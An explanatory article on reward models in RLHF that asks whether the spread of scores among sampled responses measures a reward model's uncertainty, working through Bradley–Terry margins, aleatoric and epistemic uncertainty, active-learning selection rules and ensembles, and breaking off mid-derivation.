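# Does the spread of rankings among sampled responses measure a reward model's uncertainty?

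## What is a reward model, and what kinds of uncertainty can it have?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. The score stands in for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods used to train ChatGPT and later assistants. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

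A reward model's score comes without an error bar. An easy way to judge how far to trust the score is to sample several responses to the same prompt, score them all and see how widely the scores vary. Whether that spread usefully measures uncertainty depends on how the model produces the scores and which kind of uncertainty we mean.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on human choices. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label does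 not record how much better the annotator found it, or whether the name or the advice was the reason.

Most reward models get from such choices to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, derives the form that reward models use by writing each strength as the exponential of a score:

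p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two responses, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin is the difference between the two scores. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 1 gives 0.73. A margin of 2 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, which means the model predicts that the first response would win about 88 out of 100 comparisons.

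To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the average of this loss over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the same scores would give a loss of 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The labels are yes-or-no outcomes, and the scores are the numbers that best predict them.

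If a hundred people judge the same pair and 75 choose the first response, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of log 3, about 1.1, where the predicted probability is 0.75. If a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and only the influence of other pairs and the limits of training keep the margin from growing further. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same hard label, which harms calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The size of a margin therefore reflects generalisation from other comparisons at least as much as direct evidence about the pair.

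The formula also assumes one set of scores for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied preferences that depend on something the learner can't see, such as who the annotator is. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarises their result that, when pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by their average probability of winning, and this ranking can differ from the ranking by expected utility. Suppose 60% of annotators favour response A by a margin of 2, and the other 40% favour B by a margin of 6. A wins about 53% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks A first, although the average margin favours B by 1.2.

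### Only margins carry meaning

Suppose a reward model gives two responses the scores 3 and 1. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the margin at 2 and the predicted probability that the first is preferred at 0.88, so no set of comparisons could show which version is right. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions give identical preference probabilities if their difference depends only on the prompt.

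The added constant may vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 5 on a cooking question and a score of 2 on a tax question do not show that the cooking answer is better. Some developers shift the scores to average zero for each prompt, but this is a convention and adds no information. The scale of the scores does affect the model's predictions. Doubling every score turns a margin of 2 into 4 and raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

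Three reward models could fit the same labels equally well and score the same two responses as 3 and 1, as 10 and 8, and as −4 and −6. The scores for each response differ widely between models, but the first response is 2 points higher in all three. Disagreement over single scores can therefore come from the arbitrary zero point, and the uncertainty that matters for preferences is uncertainty about the margin, the difference between the two scores.

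### Two ways of using the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, also called sample-and-rank. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. A larger N makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent response, but as Liu and colleagues note, it also makes it easier to find a response that exploits an error in the reward model.

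The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers seldom maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over responses drawn from π, and it equals zero when the two distributions are identical. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty of this kind.

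The objective has an exact solution, which practical algorithms only approximate:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 2 points, the higher-scoring one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 55 times as likely with β = 0.5. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt multiplies all the terms by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. Here too, only margins affect the probabilities, as Rafailov and colleagues prove in their second result about equivalent rewards. An error in a margin changes the ratio between two probabilities exponentially, and a weak penalty (a small β) magnifies the effect.

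### Ignorance and disagreement

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or disagreement in the thing being measured, and more data of the same sort does not reduce it. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, apply this division to reward models. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty to human preferences, which differ between people and shift within one person with mood and context. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to the reward model's lack of the knowledge needed to evaluate a response.

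Two poems illustrate aleatoric uncertainty. Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, then printed both poems and asked which is better. No fact settles this, unlike a question about a president's name. Suppose annotators split evenly between the poems. Collecting ten thousand labels instead of ten would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it, so even a perfect reward model would give each poem a 0.5 probability of being preferred.

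A reward model has epistemic uncertainty if, for example, all its training comparisons concern short chat answers in English and it then has to score two long contracts in Welsh. Welsh-speaking lawyers might all agree on which contract is better, but the reward model has not been trained on any comparisons of this kind. It still outputs two scores in the usual format. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model's scores away from the labelled data as extrapolations whose form is itself a product of training. A few hundred labelled contracts would remove much of this uncertainty.

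How much of the uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the model receives as input. Some researchers give each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the margin. With a margin of 2, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response is 0.88 for a careful annotator with reliability 1 and 0.73 for an erratic one with reliability 0.5. Others, as Liu and colleagues describe, build personalised reward models that take information about the annotator as an input. If formally trained poets prefer one goldfish poem and everyone else prefers the other, such a model can predict part of the disagreement that looked like noise.

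### Splitting the variance of a label

Let Y be the label for one pair, equal to 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters. A finite set of labels does not determine θ exactly; many settings fit about equally well, and some are more plausible than others. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, applies a standard identity to this case:

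Var[Y] = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ])

For any one setting of θ, E[Y | θ] is the predicted probability p that the first response wins. The first term on the right is the epistemic part. It is the variance of p across the plausible settings, and it is large when settings that fit the existing labels equally well give different predictions for this pair. The second term is the aleatoric part. The label is random even within a single setting, with variance p(1 − p), and the second term averages that variance over the plausible settings. As labels accumulate and the plausible settings converge, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches the noise in the human judgements.

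The total variance depends only on the average predicted probability, so if that average is 0.5, the total variance is 0.25, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. The table below shows three cases, each with two equally plausible parameter settings. The last column gives the updated average after one annotator prefers the first response.

| Predictions of the two settings | Average | Epistemic term | Aleatoric term | Average after one label |
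|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.905 |

The first row is the pair of goldfish poems and the last is the pair of Welsh contracts. A prediction of 0.5 is correct for both pairs, so we can't distinguish them by that number alone. *RewardUQ* similarly decomposes the uncertainty using entropy, and defines the epistemic part as the information that the label would give about the parameters. One label would give no such information in the first row and about 0.7 bits in the last.

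An ordinary reward model has only one setting of θ, so we cannot compute variance across settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) observes that a deterministic network puts all probability on a single internal representation of each response and cannot express uncertainty about that representation. Measuring the epistemic term requires an addition, such as several separately trained models or a distribution fitted around one model's parameters.

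Researchers also disagree about whether the reward itself is random. *RewardUQ* follows the common assumption that each response has one fixed true reward and that randomness enters only when an annotator chooses between responses based on the difference in their rewards. Under that assumption, any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Lou and colleagues instead let the reward vary. Their model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for several attributes of a response, such as helpfulness and coherence, and they treat the standard deviation as aleatoric uncertainty. They measure epistemic uncertainty separately, by the disagreement among three such models. "Reward uncertainty" in a paper may therefore refer to either kind, and some of these researchers concede that the two are usually hard to tell apart in practice.

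### Where the epistemic part matters

Labels cost money, so developers want to buy them for comparisons the reward model will learn from. In the table, a single label moves the last prediction from 0.5 to about 0.9 and leaves the first unchanged. A rule that requests a label for every pair with a prediction near 0.5 would treat the two alike, and could spend much of the budget on matters of taste. One common alternative, described by Liu and colleagues, is to pick the pair whose margin has the largest variance across plausible reward models.

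The other use is deciding when to distrust a high score. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both search for responses that score well, and can find ones that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee accuracy on these responses. Past some point, the score may keep rising while true quality falls, a failure known as reward overoptimization. One proposed defence, pessimism, lowers the reward of responses whose score is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues stress that a variance penalty helps only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty. A penalty based on human disagreement would lower the reward of the goldfish poems, even though the reward model may be exactly right about them, and could fail to penalize a Welsh contract whose high score has no evidence behind it.

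## What is ranking spread, and how is it read as uncertainty?

Ranking spread is any summary of how far apart one reward model places several responses to the same prompt. To compute it, we sample K responses from the policy, score each with the reward model, sort them by score, and reduce the sorted list to one number. This requires no second model or extra training, and anyone who runs best-of-N sampling already has the scores.

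Sampling and ranking began without reward models. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana and colleagues (2020) used the term "sample-and-rank" for how their chatbot Meena chose its replies. Meena sampled 20 candidates and returned the one it gave the highest probability. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), published three months later, credits them with the term. RLHF keeps the procedure but ranks candidates by a reward model's score, so the ranking reflects what people are likely to prefer rather than what the chatbot is likely to say.

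### Four summaries of the same scores

Suppose the reward model gives five responses the scores 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0 and −1.5. Their mean is 0.5, and the average squared distance from the mean is 1.5, so the standard deviation is 1.22. (Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K, which gives 1.37.) The range, from best to worst, is 3.5. The top-two gap, between the best response and the runner-up, is 0.5.

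The mean pairwise preference entropy takes more work. Five responses form ten pairs. The sigmoid function turns each pair's margin into a predicted probability p, and the entropy of that prediction in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This entropy equals 1 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the same measure, except possibly for the base of the logarithm, to rank pairs for labelling.

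| Margin | Number of pairs | Predicted probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

The average over the ten pairs is 0.63 bits. All four statistics depend only on margins, but they otherwise behave differently. The next table adds two versions of the list, one with every sign reversed and one with every score doubled.

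| Scores | Standard deviation | Range | Top-two gap | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0, −1.5 | 1.22 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1.5, 0.0, −0.5, −1.5, −2.0 | 1.22 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 4.0, 3.0, 1.0, 0.0, −3.0 | 2.45 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Reversing the signs of the scores triples the top-two gap and doesn't change the other measures. Doubling the scores doubles the three distances but nearly halves the entropy, because larger margins mean more confident predictions. Treating high standard deviation as uncertainty therefore leads to the opposite conclusion about the last row from treating high entropy as uncertainty.

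The spread also depends on the number of sampled responses, K. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range grows from about 2.3 standard deviations with five responses to 3.7 with twenty, while the expected gap between the top two scores shrinks from 0.67 to 0.46 standard deviations. Comparing spreads between prompts therefore makes sense only at the same K.

### Why ranks alone are not enough

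It might seem simpler to throw away the scores and measure the spread of the ranks. Five responses have the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, whose mean is 3 and whose variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. Any five different scores produce the same ranks and the same variance. For K responses without ties, the average squared rank is (K + 1)(2K + 1)/6. Subtracting the square of the mean rank, (K + 1)²/4, leaves

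variance of the ranks = (K² − 1) / 12

Rank variance depends only on the number of responses sampled. The scores 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, −0.01 and −0.02 also give a rank variance of 2, although the model predicts only a 0.51 probability that the best of these responses beats the worst, compared with 0.97 for the first list above.

Ranks can have a spread if a judge ranks the same responses several times and changes its verdict. An ordinary reward model gives the same score every time, but a language model acting as a judge may sample a different answer on each run. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models to label 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo about 60%, compared with the 50% expected if each choice were random.

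Repeated runs measure the judge's own randomness. Lowering the sampling temperature reduces that randomness by making the most probable verdict more frequent, but it gives the judge no new information. A judge can also repeat the same mistake on every run.

Maystre and Grossglauser (2017), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, analyse repeated rankings produced by Quicksort, where the source of the variation is known. Quicksort picks a random item as a pivot, divides the other items by comparing each with the pivot, and sorts each group in the same way. The comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with fixed hidden scores, so items with similar scores often come out in the wrong order. Two runs usually differ, both because the comparisons are noisy and because the pivots are random. Their proof uses Ailon's theorem that a run places one item above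 another with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability for that pair, even if it never compares the two directly. With hidden scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the better item ranks higher in 62% of runs. Many repeated rankings would thus recover the difference between the scores, which a reward model outputs in one pass. The hidden scores never change, so none of the variation reflects ignorance about them.

Some reward models are random by design. The model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores an image after mixing random noise into it, so new noise can change the score and sometimes the ranking. The training formula also includes an uncertainty term for comparisons, but this term depends only on the noise level and two constants, so at a given noise level it is the same for familiar kinds of images as for images unlike anything in the training data.

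### Small margins as uncertainty

The most common reading is based on the predicted probability. A margin near zero gives a probability near 0.5, so the model seems unable to tell the responses apart. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a reward model as "maximally uncertain" when its predicted preference is about 0.5. On this reading, a narrow range of scores and a high mean entropy are signs that the model is uncertain about a prompt.

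Several papers apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made one response four times as likely as before and a second response half as likely. The implicit margin between them is 0.5 × log 8, or about 1.04, which gives a predicted probability of 0.74 that the first response is preferred.

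In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sample eight responses per prompt, which form 28 pairs, and send the pair with the smallest implicit margin for labelling. They call the margin a good proxy for uncertainty and cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that preference models of very different sizes were right roughly as often as the sigmoid of the margin predicts. Their other argument applies only to DPO, where the policy and the reference policy are identical before training, so every implicit margin starts at zero. If a margin is still close to zero after training, the policy may not have learned from comparisons of that kind.

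To check the first argument, Yang and colleagues used a stronger reward model in place of human annotators. The policy's implicit ranking agreed with it on 54–55% of the small-margin pairs and 61–63% of the large-margin pairs. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest, and more than a third of the confident rankings still differed from the stronger model's.

A small margin can also be correct. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on hard labels with one trained on soft labels, which record how divided the annotators were. The soft labels produced smaller margins, so real disagreement between people, as over the two goldfish poems, shrinks the margin.

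Near-identical responses also have small margins. Shen and colleagues calculate how much information a label gives about the weights in a reward model's final layer, treating that layer as a linear function of the response's features. The amount is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference, multiplied by a matrix built from the difference between the two responses' features. Two copies of the same response have a predicted preference of 0.5 and the highest possible entropy, but their features are identical, so the model would learn nothing from the label.

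### Wide spreads as something to learn

A reward model's scores for five different responses are like temperature readings from five rooms, so they can be far apart even if the model is reliable. The opposite interpretation, that scattered scores are a sign of an unreliable model, treats them like five readings from the same room, which would be far apart only if something were wrong with the thermometer.

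Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, give a more careful argument for attending to wide spreads. They sample several responses to a prompt, convert every margin into a probability with the sigmoid function, and call the variance of those probabilities preference variance. Each pair counts in both orders, so the mean probability is always 0.5. The five scores above have a preference variance of 0.11, and the maximum is 0.25.

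Their examples are two prompts. "Are you an AI assistant?" draws much the same reply each time, so there is little to prefer. "How to hack a computer?" can draw anything from a refusal to full instructions, and the scores differ widely. Guo and colleagues argue that the second kind of prompt is more useful for DPO, because low preference variance limits how much the policy can change. They prove that the size of the training gradient for a prompt is at most

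C · (preference variance)^(1/3)

where C depends on the model and the length of the response. The proof separates pairs whose predicted preference lies within some distance c of 0.5 from the rest. Pairs close to 0.5 contribute at most an amount proportional to c. Chebyshev's inequality limits how common the more extreme pairs are, to the preference variance divided by c². Choosing c to make the sum of the two contributions as small as possible gives the cube root.

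A tiny preference variance guarantees a small update, but a large variance doesn't guarantee a large one. The bound is also loose because it depends on the cube root of the preference variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold lowers the bound only tenfold. More importantly, the bound describes how far the policy can move, not how certain or accurate the reward model's scores are. When Guo and colleagues extend the bound to preference variance computed with a separate reward model, they must add an error term that includes the greatest distance between that model's scores and the true rewards, which can't be calculated from the spread.

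Preference variance has an exact relation to the small-margin reading. For any probability, (p − 0.5)² = 0.25 − p(1 − p). Averaging over pairs gives

preference variance = 0.25 − average of p(1 − p)

The last term is the average variance of the label that the reward model predicts. Ranking prompts by preference variance therefore puts them in the reverse of their order by this average variance.

Preference variance also differs from the standard deviation of the scores, because the sigmoid changes little once the margin between two scores is large. Four responses with a score of 0 and one with a score of −20 have a standard deviation of 8, more than six times that of the original five responses, but their preference variance is slightly lower, at 0.10.

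### One measure of "certainty", two signs

Muldrew and colleagues use the same DPO margin as Yang and colleagues but select from the other end of the scale. For two responses sampled from the current policy, they compute

certainty = |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|

where r̂ is the implicit reward. They prioritise pairs with higher values. They agree that a large margin means the model is confident, and they want labels for those pairs because the model may be confidently wrong. Their dispute with Yang and colleagues is about which labels to buy.

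The DPO gradient gives a reason to choose pairs with large margins. It weights each comparison by σ(r̂(loser) − r̂(winner)). At a margin of 4, a label that contradicts the model has a weight of 0.98 and a label that confirms it has a weight of 0.02. At a margin of zero, the weight is 0.5 either way. Large-margin pairs therefore get more weight on average than zero-margin pairs only if the model ranks more than half of them wrongly. Muldrew and colleagues expect frequent errors early in training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the error rate on large-margin pairs after an initial round of DPO was 37–39%, which is below half.

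Muldrew and colleagues' full rule also uses the policy's entropy. They draw a large batch of prompts, keep those with the highest entropy, and sample two responses to each. GPT-4 then labels the pairs with the largest margins, in place of people.

Later papers have not always kept the original direction of selection. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) includes "Preference Certainty" among its baselines and credits it to Muldrew and colleagues. Its appendix gives the same formula, but says that the baseline selects the samples with the "lowest certainty scores", where the model is least sure of the order. The main text also says that the baseline prioritises low confidence. The appendix reverses the combined rule too, keeping high-entropy prompts and then choosing the smallest margins. If the experiments followed this description, the baseline tested the opposite of the original proposal,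 and its results are evidence about selecting small margins.

The wider disagreement over margins also arises partly because people compute them from different models. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that earlier studies favoured either large explicit margins, from a separate reward model, or small implicit margins, from the policy. One criterion can select a pair that the other rejects. Huang and colleagues subtract the size of the implicit margin from the size of the explicit one, which favours pairs that the reward model separates clearly but the policy does not yet.

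One of their examples also shows that a wide margin doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A reward model preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one by 6.2 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 0.998, while the policy's implicit reward favoured the correct answer by 5.5 points. But the distinction between explicit and implicit margins cannot explain why Muldrew and colleagues disagree with Xu and colleagues, because both papers define certainty by the implicit margin.

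### The policy's entropy is a different quantity

The entropy in the rule of Muldrew and colleagues is the policy's predictive entropy, which measures how varied the policy's responses are:

H(π) = −average of log π(y | x), over responses y drawn from π

A policy's entropy can be estimated by sampling responses, adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each one, and averaging the totals. The calculation doesn't use preferences or rewards. If someone asks for a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 and the policy chooses evenly, its entropy is about 10 bits, though no answer is better than another. If the policy always gives one of two stock answers to a legal question, its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if the reward model has never seen a comparison between legal answers.

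Meena's outputs illustrate how a model's likely replies can differ from the ones people might prefer. For the question "Why do you like the ocean?", its sampled replies had log-probability scores between about −13 and −18. Beam search, which looks for highly probable text, found replies scoring between about −1.7 and −3.3. Most of them were variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love it." Adiwardana and colleagues judged these repetitive and uninteresting.

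Shen and colleagues blur the distinction between the entropy of a policy's responses and uncertainty about preferences when they say that Muldrew and colleagues select pairs with predicted preferences near 0.5 to maximise predictive entropy. Muldrew and colleagues' entropy concerns the policy's responses, while their margin concerns preferences. If the entropy also concerned preferences, their combined rule would select for margins close to zero and then for large margins, which would make no sense. Muldrew and colleagues do hypothesise a connection between the two, in that they expect the implicit preferences to be wrong more often on prompts where the policy's entropy is high.

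On problems with a single right answer, variation among the policy's responses can indicate whether they are correct. Xu and colleagues sample eight solutions to each mathematics or physics problem and record the share that reach the same final answer. The correlation between this share and accuracy ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across three datasets and four rounds of training. However, agreement doesn't reveal errors that the policy makes consistently. To find those, Xu and colleagues select high-agreement problems whose internal representations lie far from those of problems with verified answers. Neither agreement between responses nor a margin measures this distance. In the last round, with a Llama model, 83–87% of the selected cases were wrong.

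### Uncertainty about a preference and about a reward

*RewardUQ* puts margin-based methods, including that of Muldrew and colleagues, in a separate category. These methods use the margin to measure uncertainty about which response people prefer, without modelling uncertainty about the reward. The methods *RewardUQ* tests give each response a score with a lower and an upper bound. The highest plausible probability that people prefer a given response is calculated from its upper bound and the other response's lower bound, and the lowest from its lower bound and the other's upper bound.

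Two responses with scores of 2 and 0 have a margin of 2 and a predicted preference probability of 0.88. If each score could be off by 0.25, the margin lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the preference probability between 0.82 and 0.92. If each could be off by 1.5, the margin lies between −1 and 5, and the preference probability between 0.27 and 0.99, so the model might have the order backwards. The standard deviation, range, top-two gap and preference entropy of the two scores are the same in both cases.

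## Can one model's spread show what the model does not know?

Ranking spread measures variation across responses with the reward model's parameters fixed. Epistemic uncertainty is variation across plausible parameter settings with the responses fixed.

Both fit into one table, with a row for each parameter setting and a column for each response. This one has two equally plausible settings and two equally likely responses:

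| | Response A | Response B | Average | Variance across responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Setting 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Variance across settings | 12.25 | 20.25 | 16 | |

A trained reward model gives us a single row. The variance of its scores is 1 if it has setting 1 and 0 if it has setting 2.

### How ignorance gets into the spread

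The four scores in the table have a variance of 16.5, which we can split by rows or by columns. The variance within a row averages 0.5, and the row averages have a variance of 16. The variance within a column averages 16.25, and the column averages have a variance of 0.25. Both pairs add up to 16.5 by the law of total variance, which holds whenever we draw the parameters and the response independently.

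Let y be a response from the policy and let θ be a parameter setting from the posterior, the probability distribution over settings given the labels. Setting the two splits equal and moving one term across gives

E_θ[Var_y r] = Var_y[E_θ r] + E_y[Var_θ r] − Var_θ[E_y r]

or 0.5 = 0.25 + 16.25 − 16 in the table. The left side is the variance we should expect from one reward model whose parameters are a random draw from the posterior. The term Var_y[E_θ r] is the spread of the best-estimate scores, meaning each response's average score over the posterior. The other two terms together measure ignorance about relative scores.

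The subtraction matters because most of the disagreement in the table is about whether both responses score around 2 or around 10. Comparisons can't be used to resolve this, since preferences depend only on the margin between the two scores. Removing this disagreement leaves 0.25, which comes from disagreement about whether the margin is 2 or 0.

The same point follows from a formula in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gives the variance of a reward model's scores as half the average squared margin between two responses drawn independently from the policy. For any pair, the squared margin averaged over the posterior equals the square of the average margin plus the variance of the margin. Uncertainty about margins therefore raises the expected spread.

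One model gives only the sum of the variance between best-estimate scores and the variance due to uncertainty about those scores. Suppose a reward model scores two responses 3 and 1. If every plausible setting gives a margin of 2, the resulting variance of 1 comes entirely from the difference between the best-estimate scores. If half the plausible settings give a margin of 2 and the other half give −2, the best estimates are tied, and the expected variance of 1 comes entirely from uncertainty. The reward model outputs 3 and 1 in both cases. Sampling more responses would not distinguish them, because every score would still come from the same setting.

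Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate a similar mixture of sources of variation when they compare system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before a user's question. Measured success rates differ partly because some system prompts are better and partly because responses are random. If a system prompt succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a variance of 0.125 over two responses and about 0.002 over 128. Gao and colleagues sample 128 responses for each system prompt, estimate the variance due to randomness and subtract it from the total variance. They can do this because they can repeat the random step. The equivalent for a reward model is to obtain several parameter settings, for example by training several models.

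*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions and tested on the four datasets of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The median variance across the ten scores for an accepted response ranged from 3.81 on chat to 5.14 on safety, a standard deviation of about two points. Some of this variance could reflect different zero points in the models' scores, so the paper also compares the margins between accepted and rejected responses. The models disagreed about the margins too, though much less on reasoning questions. Scores from any one of the models would not have revealed this disagreement.

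### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of two features. One is how directly the response answers the question, which varied widely in the training comparisons. The other is the quality of its legal drafting in Welsh, which did not vary at all. The best estimates of the weights are 2 for directness and 0 for drafting. Under the posterior, the weights are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.01 for directness and 1 for drafting.

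If two responses differ by d₁ in directness and d₂ in drafting, then

margin = 2d₁

standard deviation of the margin = √(0.01 d₁² + d₂²)

| Difference (directness, drafting) | Margin | Standard deviation of the margin | Predicted preference | 95% range of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 to 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
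| (0.01, 0) | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.505 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

The two pairs with a margin of 2 look the same to anyone who sees only the scores. The order is practically certain for the pair that differs only in directness, but there is about a 16% chance that it is wrong for the pair that also differs in drafting.

The two small margins are just as ambiguous. The responses that differ by 0.01 in directness are near-duplicates, so the model's prediction of almost exactly 0.5 is well founded. The responses that differ only in drafting are tied because the model hasn't learned how drafting affects preferences. More labels could show that people strongly prefer either one.

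New labels must reduce epistemic uncertainty on average, but they don't have to reduce the spread. Suppose we collect 400 comparisons between responses that differ only in drafting, by 1, and annotators are indifferent. The drafting weight stays at 0 and its variance falls from 1 to about 0.01. For the pair with the difference (1, 2), the standard deviation of the margin falls from 2.0 to 0.22, while the margin stays at 2. If annotators instead favoured good drafting with a weight of 1.5, the margin would grow from 2 to 5 as the uncertainty fell, and if they disliked it with a weight of −1, the margin would fall to 0.

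Image classifiers have the same problem, because they turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and a preference prediction uses the two-class version of that function. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) quotes an earlier warning that softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence".

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) trained image classifiers on larger and larger subsets of two datasets, one of which included ambiguous digits, to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. As the subsets grew, the entropy of the predictions stayed roughly the same. The density of the training data around the test images, measured in the network's internal features, increased, as we would expect if epistemic uncertainty was falling. A single network can therefore help to measure epistemic uncertainty if we also keep information about its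 training data, which its output probabilities alone do not contain.

### Ties or arbitrary gaps

Whether a wide or a narrow spread signals ignorance depends on how developers train the model, so we can't apply one rule to every model.

In a reward model with fixed features and a linear final layer, each comparison changes the weights only along the difference between the two responses' features. If no training pair differs in drafting, the labels never change the drafting weight, so its final value depends on choices unrelated to human preferences.

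A penalty on large weights pulls a weight to zero if the training data never varied in that weight's direction. The Bayesian linear model in *RewardUQ* uses such a penalty, which is equivalent to assuming before training that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If drafting never varied in the training data, responses that differ only in drafting then receive the same score. *Minnorm training* (2018) demonstrates the effect in deep linear networks with an algorithm that searches for the smallest weights that fit the data. The algorithm removed the weights in directions that the training inputs never varied in, and the error on new data no longer depended on the size of the random starting weights.

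Without a penalty, the drafting weight keeps its starting value. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derive this for linear networks trained by gradient descent to minimise squared error. Leaving aside noise in the labels, the initial error in a direction shrinks over training time t by the factor

e^(−λt/τ)

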